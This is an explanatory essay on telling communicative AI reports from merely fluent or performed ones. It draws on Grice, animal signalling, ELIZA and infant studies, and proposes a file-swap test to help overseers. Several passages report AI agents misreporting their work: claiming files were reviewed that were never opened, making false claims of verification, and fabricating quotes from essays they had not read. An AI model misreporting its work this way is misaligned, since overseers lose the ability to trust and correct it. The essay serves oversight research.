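# How human overseers can tell communicative AI outputs from fluent or performed ones

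## What makes an output communicative rather than merely fluent?

An AI system that reviews a file will often finish with a sentence such as "I checked the file and found no errors." An overseer is the person who reads that sentence and must decide whether to rely on the system, correct it or stop it. The decision is difficult because the system can produce the same sentence in at least three ways.

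Suppose an AI system reports that it checked a file and found no errors. The report is communicative if the system read the file, found nothing wrong, and would have written something else had it found an error. The output then depends on the state it describes, so the overseer can use it to learn about the file. If the system never opened the file and wrote the sentence because reviews usually end that way, the output is merely fluent, since the system would have written the same words about a file full of mistakes. It is also performed, because it presents an activity that did not take place. If the system found an error and wrote the sentence to hide it from the overseer, the output is deceptive. This fits the notion of lying in Anthropic's research on honesty techniques, where a model lies when it generates statements it believes to be false.

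*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested *agents*, AI systems that open files and run programs on their own, and found that they left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In most of these incomplete runs (59% to 96%, depending on the model), the agent's report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review, which the record in the agent's own context contradicted, or did not mention the gap. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts confirmed false claims that work was complete or verified, ranging from 17 for Anthropic's Opus model to 55 for its Sonnet model. Some of these claims came in runs that passed the task in full, so an agent can do the job properly and still misreport it. Counts like these establish that a report was false, but not whether the agent was hiding something or its closing sentence simply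 had nothing to do with what it had done.

The wording may not help either. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a single working session in which Anthropic's model Fable 5 produced accurate tables from result files and three unsupported claims, including a description of what a script did, all in the same tone. The author caught the inventions by noticing inconsistencies and checking the source documents. The model then wrote that it had made the claims up to sound complete, but an overseer should be slow to accept even that explanation, because an admission usually follows a challenge.

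### Why truth is a separate matter

If the unread file happens to be clean, "no errors" is true, and the overseer who believes it is right by luck. She has learned nothing about the file, because she would have read the same sentence if it had been full of errors.

Sometimes a system also does check and still gets it wrong. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compares agents given the same tool responses with and without disclosures about the result. Agents overclaimed much less when they had the disclosures, in every family of cases except those about provenance. If an agent searches an archive and passes on a misleading reply, its report is false but still depends on the evidence it had, so the remedy is a better search tool.

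A lie is harder to place. The system that hides an error uses its sentence much as an honest reviewer would, to get the overseer to believe that the file is clean, and in that sense a lie communicates. But if the system writes "no errors" over clean and faulty files alike, the sentence carries no news about the file, and someone who sees only the sentence is as badly off as if nobody had opened it. The difference lies behind the sentence. A deceiving system has found the error, so questioning it or measuring its internal workings might bring the finding out. A system that never looked has no finding to bring out. (A liar who always wrote the exact opposite of what it found would be perfectly informative to anyone who had caught on.)

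### Signals, cues and coercion

*The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) uses the definition of communication most relevant here, which comes from Thom Scott-Phillips, who studies the evolution of language. An act or bodily structure is a signal if it affects other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the receiver's response evolved too. If only the signal or only the response evolved for that purpose, the interaction isn't communication. Biologists define communication without mentioning truth, and this definition doesn't mention information either.

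| | Did the sender's behaviour evolve to affect the receiver? | Did the receiver's response evolve to be affected by it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Yes | Yes | A dog's bared teeth as a threat |
| Cue | No | Yes | A predator's height |
| Coercion | Yes | No | A push |

A cue can turn into a signal. According to a hypothesis Smit reports, dogs once bared their teeth only because they were about to bite. Other animals that noticed could flee in time, and selection on both the dogs and these animals then turned the cue into a separate threat display.

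Overseers also have cues. If a system returns its verdict on a four-hundred-page file after two seconds, the delay is informative, although nobody designed it to inform them. Machines also communicate with people in the biologists' broad sense. Bonard (2024) remarks in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* that a chatbot has already done this when it correctly answers a question.

### Grice and the open intention

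Linguists and philosophers usually ask for more than fluency, and they take their standard from Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957). Grice, a British philosopher of language, distinguished two uses of the verb "mean". Certain spots mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. If the spots really mean measles, the patient has measles, but the rings can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken and there are seats left. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural, and he asked what nonnatural meaning consists in.

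Grice first proposed that a person means something by an act if he intends it to induce a belief in an audience. He rejected this because of cases like a man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will think B is the murderer. The man intends to induce a belief, but he has not told the detective anything, and his plan depends on the detective not noticing that intention. Bonard adds a scene in which the detective asks who the murderer could be, and the man tells him it was B by looking him in the eye, taking out a handkerchief they both know is B's, and throwing it on the ground.

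Grice thought that openly intending someone to believe something is still not enough to count as meaning it. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly wants her to believe that John is dead, but the head itself is the proof. Similarly, if I show Mr. X a photograph of his wife with another man, he will draw his conclusion whatever he thinks of my purposes, and he would have drawn it had I left the photograph in his room by accident. If I draw the same scene instead, his conclusion depends on whether he thinks I am informing him or just doodling. So for Grice, a speaker means something when he intends to produce a belief *by means of* the hearer's recognition of that intention. Later writers call this ostensive communication, in which the sender openly shows an intention to inform and the receiver recognises it.

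The lie about the file counts as telling because the liar intends the overseer to believe the sentence and is as open about that intention as an honest reviewer. The liar hides only that the sentence is false. The planted handkerchief does not count as telling because the intention behind it is hidden.

An overseer's evidence can be like the photograph or like the drawing. A log of which files the system opened is like the photograph, and would persuade her even if she came across it by chance. The sentence "I checked the file" is like the drawing, and persuades her only because she thinks it comes from something that is trying to tell her what it found. If it doesn't, the sentence is like a doodle and doesn't support her conclusion. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can have the intentions that Grice requires, but an overseer doesn't need to settle that dispute to apply the weaker requirement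 that the output depend on what it purports to convey.

### How a language model comes to write the sentence

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the network on a very large body of writing by adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that actually came next. This procedure allows a model to write "I checked" without checking, but it also allows the claim to depend on a real check. When an agent opens a file, the software adds the contents to the text that the model is continuing, and those contents can raise the probability of "no errors" or of "one error, on line 40". Knowing that a model predicts the next word therefore isn't enough to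 tell whether a given sentence is merely fluent. We also need to know what the prediction depended on.

Most developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare the model's answers, a second model often learns to imitate their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. Raters can reward only what they notice, so a rater who does not open the file will approve of the sentence whether or not the system opened it. That approval does not train the system to write the sentence only when it has checked. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested RLHF-trained versions of Meta's Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b and reports that the training moved their output towards indifference to truth. Both models are small and old, so the result is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is in current systems.

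RLHF resembles evolution on the sender's side of the biologists' table, since it keeps outputs because of their effect on a receiver. The receiver's side fits less neatly, because people learned to believe plain, well-formed reports from dealing with other people. Smit mentions male birds that can add red to their plumage because females already prefer red, the colour of the seeds they eat. If training favours a phrase because readers already trust similar phrases, that phrase looks more like the red plumage than like a signal that sender and receiver both shaped.

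Many models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning text that precedes the answer. An overseer can read it, but the model produces it word by word like everything else it writes, so "let me re-read line 40" needs the same scrutiny as "I checked". A probe instead uses the model's activations, the large arrays of numbers the network computes as it processes text. To build one, researchers collect activations for many examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and train a small classifier to recover the label from the activations alone. Activations did not arise to persuade a reader, so what a probe detects is closer to a cue than to a signal.

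### ELIZA

ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s, showed how little it takes to seem communicative. The program is simple enough to understand completely. Lane, Hay and colleagues restored it to working order from a printout in Weizenbaum's archives (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025).

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that scanned each typed sentence for keywords and worked on the one with the highest rank. Each keyword had templates that cut the sentence into parts and rules that put the parts back together. Weizenbaum compared this to a foreigner who catches only the words "I am" and, wishing to seem sympathetic, asks "How long have you been" and repeats the sounds that came after. The same method turned "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" by exchanging the pronouns and adding a stock phrase in front. If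 a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed a filler such as "Please go on" or sometimes brought back an earlier remark that had contained the word "my", which looked much like memory.

DOCTOR, the script that made ELIZA famous, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects the patient's own words back. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) stress that it was one of several scripts for a general platform (another tutored mathematics). But the choice of role accounted for much of ELIZA's effect, because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum saw that speakers supply this assumption themselves, and that it sustains their sense of "being heard and understood".

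Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He also said that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. In 1976 he wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Later writers called the tendency to read understanding into a program's words the Eliza effect. These stories are weak evidence because they are anecdotes from the program's inventor. Berry and Ciston (2024) also compared archive copies of the best-known ELIZA dialogue and found that someone had tidied it before publication. They considered whether the secretary was a composite figure, but later believed they had identified her.

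Weizenbaum's conclusion in 1966 was more about credibility than delusion. People were beginning to base important decisions on computer output, and those responsible had to judge, as ELIZA's users did, how far to believe it. He noted that ELIZA had so far been designed to conceal its lack of understanding, and that a useful successor would have to reveal it.

### Four kinds of dependence

ELIZA's replies were not random. They depended heavily on what the user typed, and it takes some vocabulary to say what was missing.

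The general notion is contingency. An output is contingent on something if it would have been different had that thing been different. For example, a summary written in French because the request was in French is contingent on the language of the request. Almost every output is contingent on something, so calling an output contingent conveys little unless we specify what it is contingent on.

An output is state-dependent if it varies with the sender's own evidence, knowledge or internal state. If someone replaces a clean file with a copy that contains a glaring mistake and changes nothing else, a system that checks the file will report the mistake. The output also has to depend on the right state. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes numbers that an AI research agent never produced from numbers it produced but reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. A misattributed number depends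 on a real result, but not the one the reader thinks it describes.

An output is responsive when it depends on what the partner has just said or done. ELIZA was very responsive. For example, when a user said they were unhappy, it asked whether coming here would help them not to be unhappy. But its replies lacked state dependence, because it had no findings or opinions of its own for them to depend on. Developmental psychologists often call responsive behavior "contingent," as when a mother's reply promptly follows her baby's babble. A reader who applies that usage to machines could easily mistake a chatbot's responsiveness for state dependence.

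A system is consistent if the content of its output stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. A system that reviews an unchanged file three times and reports no errors each time is consistent. ELIZA was not, because it cycled through stock replies and could answer the same sentence differently the next time. But a system that always writes "no errors" without opening the file is also fully consistent.

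## Can a machine's output count as communication at all?

Something without a mind can produce state-dependent output. A railway departure board changes when a train runs late, but nobody supposes the board wants to inform passengers. Grice's standard is higher because it requires the speaker to intend the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can meet that standard, and some think it is the wrong standard to apply.

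### The case for denial

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, makes the best-known argument against counting a machine's output as communication. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can still pass as B by praising the idea, because B used to greet A's ideas that way. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to defend herself with a few sticks, the octopus can't help, because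 it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and the communicative intent behind them, which concerns something outside language. A system that learns from words alone has no access to that intent, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

The octopus story has turned out to be a poor prediction of where models fail. Today's models give sensible advice about bears, since people have written a lot about bears. The story's argument about meaning could survive that, but it depends on the octopus having nothing except the messages. An agent that opens a file has more, because it has the file its report is about, and the contents reach the model as text. Similarly, an octopus proofreading the messages would have everything it needed.

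More recently, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that any expression has many possible interpretations, and that only the speaker's intentions settle which one is correct. It concludes that language models' outputs have no meaning because the models have no such intentions.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, accept half of this. They think chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, for three reasons. First, the reward model used in RLHF scores particular texts, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour texts that convey any given proposition. Second, forming an intention commits an agent to something and closes off other options, and it is unclear that picking high-scoring text involves any commitment. Third, the scores reflect what crowd workers preferred in general, whereas Grice's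 speaker intends to affect the mind of a particular hearer.

But they deny that a sentence needs an intention behind it to have its ordinary meaning. Suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to their child and accidentally sends it to a nurse, who then tests a patient at four. The doctor didn't intend to instruct the nurse, but the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. It would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message had only seemed to mean something. Similarly, "I checked the file" can have its normal meaning even if the system that wrote it meant nothing. This seems right, and overseers rely on this view whenever they call such a sentence false.

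Even if the sentence is meaningful, the system may not be *asserting* it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes descriptive accounts of assertion from normative ones, which treat norms as essential to the practice. *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) argues that an entity can assert only if it produces outputs whose function is to describe and, as a normative condition, the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first condition. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that the model still can't be sanctioned.

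A colleague who keeps reporting checks he never made will lose his reputation and perhaps his job, and he knows this when he writes the report. An overseer can stop using a model, or complain to a developer who then retrains it, but someone who thinks retraining is a sanction will resist the conclusion that the model faces no sanction comparable to the colleague's. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) gives weight to the objections to chatbot assertion but still takes the idea seriously, and proposes a middle category in which chatbots are "proto-assertors". Butlin and Viebahn point out that people can use an AI system to make assertions on their own behalf. If an accounting firm puts its name to a model's report, the firm has asserted that the accounts are clean, and a client can hold the firm to that assertion.

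### Testing for the capacities

Bonard proposes to test machines roughly as psychologists study people, rather than argue from first principles, and calls this the mental-behavioural methodology. One reason is that, although Weizenbaum could show that ELIZA didn't understand anyone by explaining how its short program worked, nobody can do the same for a network with billions of internal numbers. Another is that we know other people communicate even though we don't understand how their brains work.

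A researcher using it starts by choosing the best available theory of human communication and deciding what stretch of communication it covers, for example written English. She then lists the capacities that a communicator needs according to that theory. On a broadly Gricean theory, a communicator has to be able to:

- mean something by a sign;
- follow the principles that conversation relies on, such as being relevant;
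- keep track of what both parties take for granted;
- know what words literally mean;
- work out what a speaker leaves unsaid;
- master the concepts involved.

Next she finds or designs behavioural tests for these capacities and gives them to the system. If the system does as well as people do, she counts this as evidence that it can genuinely communicate with them.

One of the tests is the false belief task. Sally puts her candy in a box and leaves, and somebody moves it to a basket. Children are then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. Young children tend to name the basket, where the candy is, because they have trouble attributing to Sally a belief they know is false. Another kind of test is about what speakers leave unsaid. Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer to the party, and Pauline answers, "He forgot his wallet." Anyone who expects her answer to be relevant will infer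 that there is no beer.

The results Bonard collected come from 2023 or earlier, when most researchers thought that models lacked a human-like grasp of other minds, and they provide little evidence about current systems. The method doesn't depend on these results.

Bonard also states a strong version, in which a system can communicate if it passes suitable tests for all the capacities that a correct theory names as necessary and sufficient for communication. The conclusion therefore depends on both the theory and the tests. If an overseer thinks the theory has a 70% chance of being correct, and the tests have an 80% chance of being suitable if it is, then a perfect score supports the conclusion through this argument with a probability of 56%. If the capacities were sufficient but not necessary, a system that failed the tests might still communicate in some other way.

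The method presupposes functionalism, the theory that a type of mental state is defined by its typical causes and effects. Fear, for instance, is whatever arises from noticing danger and leads to avoidance. If communicative intentions are also defined this way, silicon systems could have them, as brains do. The method also requires more than the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human in conversation. The method's tests are supposed to reveal the processes that produce the behaviour.

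### Three difficulties

A system can pass a test without having the capacity that the test is for. An image classifier may seem to recognise cows but fail when there is no grass in the background, because it has learned to look for grass. BERT, an early language model from Google, matched people on a standard test of language understanding but did very badly on a version with slightly different wording, because it had relied on keywords that happened to go with the right answers. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Bonard recommends three precautions, which he admits are only heuristics: using test material that differs systematically from the training data, being reluctant to credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score, and studying closely what the system learns easily.

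They also leave a deeper problem, which Bonard illustrates with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Ned Block. In it, future scientists know enough psychology to predict what a woman called Val would say in response to anything she might hear. They put all her responses in an enormous table inside a robot. When the robot hears a sentence, it looks it up and says what Val would have said. Talking to it is just like talking to Val, but the only intelligence belongs to Val and the scientists. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal process that produces it.

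Bonard agrees, and replies that his tests can be fine-grained enough to identify the process. The robot would pass the false belief task but fail a test of the steps between hearing and speaking. He counts response times, the effects of damage and even activity inside a brain or an artificial network as "behaviour". This answers Block, but the decisive tests now require us to examine the inside of the system, and the method was attractive because we didn't have to understand it.

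The last difficulty is consciousness. Some theories of communication require a hearer to be conscious of what a speaker says, and a system might pass every test without being conscious of anything. Bonard responds by distinguishing two senses of consciousness. In the first, information is conscious if it is available for reasoning, action and report, which tests can in principle detect. The second is what an experience feels like from the inside, and there may be no way to test a machine for that. He thinks most theories of communication need only the first kind. He grants that someone expressing grief may want a friend who can feel grief too, and that a machine without feelings might then fall short. But this would affect only some kinds of communication, and reporting on a file doesn't seem to be one of them.

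### Training objectives and black boxes

Many people think the tests are unnecessary because they know what developers train a language model to do. Bonard cites the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that GPT-3 had no apparent goals beyond completing text. Bonard also cites an earlier version of Butlin and Viebahn's argument, in which they claimed that Google's PaLM did not assert anything because it merely selected likely words.

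Bonard replies that a system can acquire intermediate goals while pursuing the one it was given. The easiest way to predict what a writer will say next might be to work out what the writer means to communicate, and a network trained hard enough to predict well might learn to do that. Animals plausibly develop sophisticated goals that serve very basic ones. The same reply answers anyone who treats Stone and Stojnić's points about reward models as proof that chatbots lack the relevant intentions, though Stone and Stojnić themselves say only that chatbots "may well" lack them. The reply shows only that the training objective doesn't rule out communicative goals, and Bonard does not claim that any model has them.

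He also thought nobody could find out by examining the network, which was more plausible in 2023 than it is now. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. Before starting the line, the model had activated candidates for its last word, such as "rabbit". When Anthropic's researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". So training to predict the next word had produced a target several words ahead, which is the kind of thing Bonard said could happen.

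The same result weakens his premise that the network is a black box. If researchers can find a planned rhyme, they might find an intention to inform, or fail to find one where they would expect it. That is still a long way off. The Anthropic researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and planning a rhyme is much simpler than planning to change a reader's mind. For now, it makes sense to combine internal evidence with behavioural tests, as Bonard himself recommends.

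### Communication on the receiver's side

Unlike the accounts above, which look to the sender, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that communication is complete only when a receiver understands. He described it as three selections: someone selects information, selects a way of uttering it, and then a receiver understands, which means distinguishing what the utterance conveys from the act of conveying it. The receiver never has access to the sender's mind, and the two don't need to have the same thing in mind.

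*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) presents Elena Esposito's view that an algorithm takes part in communication if people interpret its output and build on it. The algorithm need not mean or understand anything, but its output must be able to surprise people, so it can be neither fully predictable nor random. Esposito calls this contingency. The term is confusing here because "contingent" can also mean "dependent", and an output can surprise a reader without depending on anything the reader wants to know about.

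Fenoglio adds an account of who is answerable for what, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom. For Brandom, asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge, and those others keep score of who has committed to what and with what right. Fenoglio argues that when a person talks to a language model, only the person keeps score. She decides whether an output is correct, people bear the consequences of acting on it, and an output that nobody reads has no standing. He thinks this would remain true of a far more capable model, and that no behaviour could show otherwise, because having a commitment depends on one's position in a social practice. (He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.) He therefore regards "hallucination", the usual term for a model's fabrications, as a misnomer, because the process that produced the output never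 undertook to provide the grounded claim the reader expected.

This describes an overseer's responsibilities well, including the risk that a more fluent system will make them easier to forget. It helps less with the decision she has to make. Suppose two agents send her the same sentence about the same file, but only one of them opened the file. She reads both sentences the same way and is equally answerable for relying on either. The two cases look alike on Fenoglio's three conditions, but they differ in what the machine did, which is what she needs to know.

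### The model as an actor

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character set up by its training and the conversation so far. A chatbot that writes "I checked the file" is playing an assistant who checked the file. This lets us use ordinary words like "knows" and "lies" about the character without taking a position on whether they apply to the machine.

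Their best example is the game of twenty questions. The chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the player's yes-or-no questions, and names the object when the player gives up. If the player regenerates that last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well, because it had never settled on one. In the previous section's terms, "I have thought of an object" was a performed output.

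*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) also treats talking to a chatbot as make-believe and connects this with how people learn from scientific instruments.

A role-played report can still be informative. Suppose a chatbot writes "teapot" in its reasoning text before the game starts, and that text stays available to it and guides its answers. It is playing the same character as before, but now its answers depend on a choice it has made. So an overseer who knows that a chatbot is playing an assistant who checks files can't tell from that alone whether it checked any.

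### What an overseer can test anyway

The four positions give an overseer different things to look for.

| Position | What matters for communication | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Denial (Bender and Koller; Butlin and Viebahn) | An intention to inform; for assertion, a descriptive function and openness to sanction | A person or organisation that stands behind the report |
| Capacity testing (Bonard) | The capacities named by the best theory of communication | Human-level results on varied tests, with shortcuts ruled out |
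| Receiver's side (Esposito; Fenoglio) | A reader who interprets the output and carries on from it | Her own grounds for accepting it, and who will answer for the consequences |
| Role play (Shanahan and colleagues) | The character that the model is playing | What set up the character, and whether the answer changes when she generates it again |

None of these shows whether a given sentence depends on a given file. A system could pass all of Bonard's tests and still write "no errors" without checking the file, as people sometimes do.

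But she can test for that dependence directly by carrying out the file swap imagined in the previous section. She keeps the file's name, its length and her request the same, and runs the system several times on both the clean file and the copy with the planted error, because the choice of words is partly random. If the system usually reports the error in the altered copy and hardly ever reports one in the clean file, the report depends on what is in the file. She should repeat the test with different kinds of errors, since a system might have a shortcut for spotting one kind. A good result on short files also may not carry over to long ones.

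Everyone in the dispute can accept the result. Bender and Koller could still deny that the system means anything by its report, and Fenoglio could still say that only the overseer is answerable for it. Even Block's robot could pass, if its table had an entry for every possible file. The overseer could learn about the file from the robot, even though it would not be communicating in Bonard's sense.

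Stone and Stojnić discuss a case that shows how such a test can go wrong. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help her choose which to send to a literary agent. It praised them warmly but vaguely. She asked whether it was really reading them, since its response to the last one hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. ChatGPT replied that it was reading "every word", and that the line about Madonna and a phrase about Instagram had stuck with it. It then quoted both, but Guinzburg had written neither. ChatGPT had taken the two topics from her question and made up the rest, so its answer responded to her question but did not depend on the essay. If she had asked it to name a celebrity in the essay, it could not have found the answer in her question.

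## How do people recognise communication when words give no help?

Guinzburg's question contained the words ChatGPT needed for a convincing answer. In some psychology experiments, participants cannot use words, so they have to notice that someone is sending a message before they can work out what it means.

Scott-Phillips (2012), in *The origins of human communication*, describes catching a waitress's eye in a coffee shop and tilting his mug in a slightly stylised way. She came over to refill it. Something about the tilt showed her that it was a message, even though people often tilt their cups without meaning anything by it. Eye contact can't be the whole explanation, since a daydreamer who tilts his cup and happens to catch a waiter's eye doesn't expect more coffee. Scott-Phillips calls the problem of showing that a signal is a signal "signalling signalhood".

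### The Embodied Communication Game

*Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication* (Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie, 2009) studies this problem with a computer game. Two players who never meet each move a stick man around their own box of four squares, which the game colours red, blue, green or yellow at random. Both players can see both stick men, but only the colours in their own box. When both have finished moving, the game reveals all the colours, and the pair scores a point if the stick men are on the same colour. At least one colour always appears in both boxes, so every round is winnable. A pair's final score is its longest run of consecutive points, so a pair is unlikely to score well by luck.

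The players have no separate channel for messages. They can communicate only by moving the stick man, which they also have to move to reach a square. The stick man jumps from the centre of one square to the centre of another, so players can't trace letters with it. Their instructions were only to coordinate and didn't mention communication.

In the first version, 24 people played in 12 pairs for 40 minutes. Seven pairs managed to communicate, with final scores between 14 and 83. The other five pairs never scored more than seven points in a row, although all the players spoke a language fluently.

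Five of the seven successful pairs developed their system in roughly the same way. They first settled on a default colour, such as red, and went straight to it whenever they had it. This works better than guessing, though it isn't communication, and it fails when one player has no red square. After this had happened a few times, the player without red would do something odd, such as running back and forth along one side of the box or circling it. Players later explained that they had meant something like "No red!" The partner, who had expected a direct walk to red, noticed the odd movement and chose a different colour. Once the pair regularly chose blue on these occasions, the movement came to mean "blue", and the players easily agreed on movements for the other two colours. In the remaining two successful pairs, one player invented a whole system and kept using it until the other understood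 it.

The default colour seems to have mattered because it gave the players something to deviate from. The researchers tested this with 12 more pairs. Whenever a pair scored, the two boxes did not share that colour in the next round, so the players could no longer succeed by always heading for the same colour. Any of the systems from the first version would still have worked perfectly once both players knew it, but only two of the 12 pairs succeeded.

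Across both versions, 17 pairs made repetitive movements that the researchers counted as attempts to signal. The partner noticed the attempt in all six pairs that had a default colour, but in only three of the 11 pairs that had none. These numbers are small, and the researchers counted an attempt as noticed only if the pair then built a system from it. A partner who noticed the signal but never worked out its meaning would therefore count as having missed it.

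Noticing a signal also didn't guarantee a high score. A player who signals "blue" can't tell whether the partner has a blue square. The best pairs learned to answer one proposal with another, and the earlier a successful pair began to do this, the higher it tended to score (the share of rounds played before it began correlated with its final score at −0.75).

### Expected efficiency

Players in the game noticed a signal when their partner stopped taking the direct route. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, think people recognise gestures in much the same way. We usually assume that other people move to get something done and won't waste effort. If we can quickly tell that a movement has no practical goal, we take it to be communicative. For example, nobody needs to hold up a thumb to handle an object.

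In their first study, 30 Americans watched a dot trace 23 different paths. The researchers told them that the dot was an anthropologist on an island who was either carrying out tasks or communicating with a helicopter overhead, and asked them to rate each path from 1 (definitely not communicating) to 7 (definitely communicating). They calculated how wasteful each path was, and called this its rarity:

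rarity = 1 − (shortest distance from start to end ÷ distance walked)

A straight walk has a rarity of 0. If the anthropologist walks 30 metres to reach a spot 10 metres away, the rarity is 0.67, and if she ends up where she started, it is 1. Rarity correlated with the average ratings at 0.80, and at 0.87 when another 30 people repeated the study. In a second study, with two further groups of 30, ratings rose as the dot retraced its path more often, even though it travelled the same total distance.

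In a third study, again with two groups of 30, the same paths appeared either on open ground or closely surrounded by lakes, which gave the anthropologist a reason for her detours. With the lakes, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 in the first group and from 4.92 to 3.06 in the second, so people were not reacting only to the shape of the path. People also use an apparent practical reason to hide a rude gesture, for instance by scratching an eye with the middle finger so that they can deny they meant anything.

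The formula treats every detour alike, so the researchers also built a model that calculated, for each place the anthropologist might be heading, how likely her path would be if she were going there. The model's estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.77. People gave higher ratings than the model to paths that doubled back to the start, and lower ratings to some paths that at first seemed to lead somewhere. So people's ratings seem to depend on how soon they can rule out a practical goal, as well as whether they can.

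Later studies used videos of a woman making familiar hand movements, such as wiping her hands. In some videos she made the movement where it would achieve nothing, and in others she made it three times. Participants saw one of these videos beside the ordinary version and had to say which one showed her communicating, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Group | Chose the displaced movement | Chose the repeated movement |
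|---|---|---|
| 40 US students | 84% | 91% |
| 40 residents of San Borja, a Bolivian town | 61% | 76% |
| 180 Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon | 56–58% | 61–63% |

The smaller effect among the Tsimane' may reflect less experience with experiments, but the groups may also have understood the task differently. An indirect question produced larger effects. The researchers asked 59 Americans and 59 Tsimane' whether the woman was alone in the room. When her movements were both displaced and repeated, Americans said that someone else was there in 95% of trials and Tsimane' in 79%, compared with about 25% and 32% when her movements were ordinary. The researchers also asked 100 Americans and 32 Tsimane' to explain in their own words what she was doing. Among explanations of the odd movements that gave her a practical or communicative goal, 81% of the American answers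 and 62% of the Tsimane' answers were communicative.

In most of these studies, participants knew they were looking for communication, and often knew that about half the videos would contain it. *Guiding Inference* starts from the hypothesis that signalling doesn't require inefficiency, and that people often reveal their goals through efficient action alone. So an odd movement is probably a useful clue that someone is communicating, but people may also communicate without one.

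People need this clue less once they already expect a message. Royka and colleagues suggest that people conversing in sign language expect each other's movements to be communicative, so they can concentrate on what the signs mean. Similarly, an overseer who reads "I checked the file" in a report doesn't wonder whether the words are a message, because written sentences nearly always are. Readers therefore immediately recognise a language model's output as a message, whereas five pairs of players failed to achieve that kind of recognition in 40 minutes.

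### What infants respond to

Babies try to work out who is communicating long before they can talk. In an early study by the psychologist John Watson, two-month-olds could move a toy above their crib by turning their heads. They turned their heads more and more, and smiled and cooed at the toy. Babies whose toy moved regardless of what they did showed no comparable reaction.

In 1998 the psychologists Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey tested whether responsiveness could also make infants treat an object as something that looks at things. *The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations* describes how they showed 12-month-olds unfamiliar objects, with or without a face, that either reacted to the infant or did not. In experiments of this kind, an object might respond to the infant's sounds and movements and then turn towards one of two targets. Infants tended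 to look where a responsive object had turned, as if following its gaze, even when it had no face. They did not do this if the object had behaved the same way regardless of what they did.

Gergely Csibra and his colleagues published an experiment in 2011 in which an eye tracker followed the gaze of 8-month-olds. Automated objects without human features either reacted to the infants' gaze or didn't. The infants followed an object's turns only if it had reacted to their gaze. The researchers concluded that responsiveness alone can create "the illusion of being addressed".

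Beier and Carey (2013) describe Watson's suggestion that, from about four months, infants prefer things that respond to them reliably but not perfectly. This preference would steer them towards other people and away from their own bodies, which respond perfectly, since a baby who kicks always sees its leg move.

Tibor Tauzin and György Gergely tested a related idea in *Variability of signal sequences in turn-taking exchanges* (2019). Infants watched animations in which two unfamiliar shapes took turns making groups of three sounds, either musical tones or Morse code beeps. In one condition, the second shape always repeated the first shape's sounds exactly. In another, it repeated some of the sounds and changed the rest, for example answering A–B–C with A–D–E. One of the shapes then turned towards one of two objects. Infants looked longer at that object than at the other if the replies had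 varied, but not if they had been identical or if a single shape had made varied sounds on its own.

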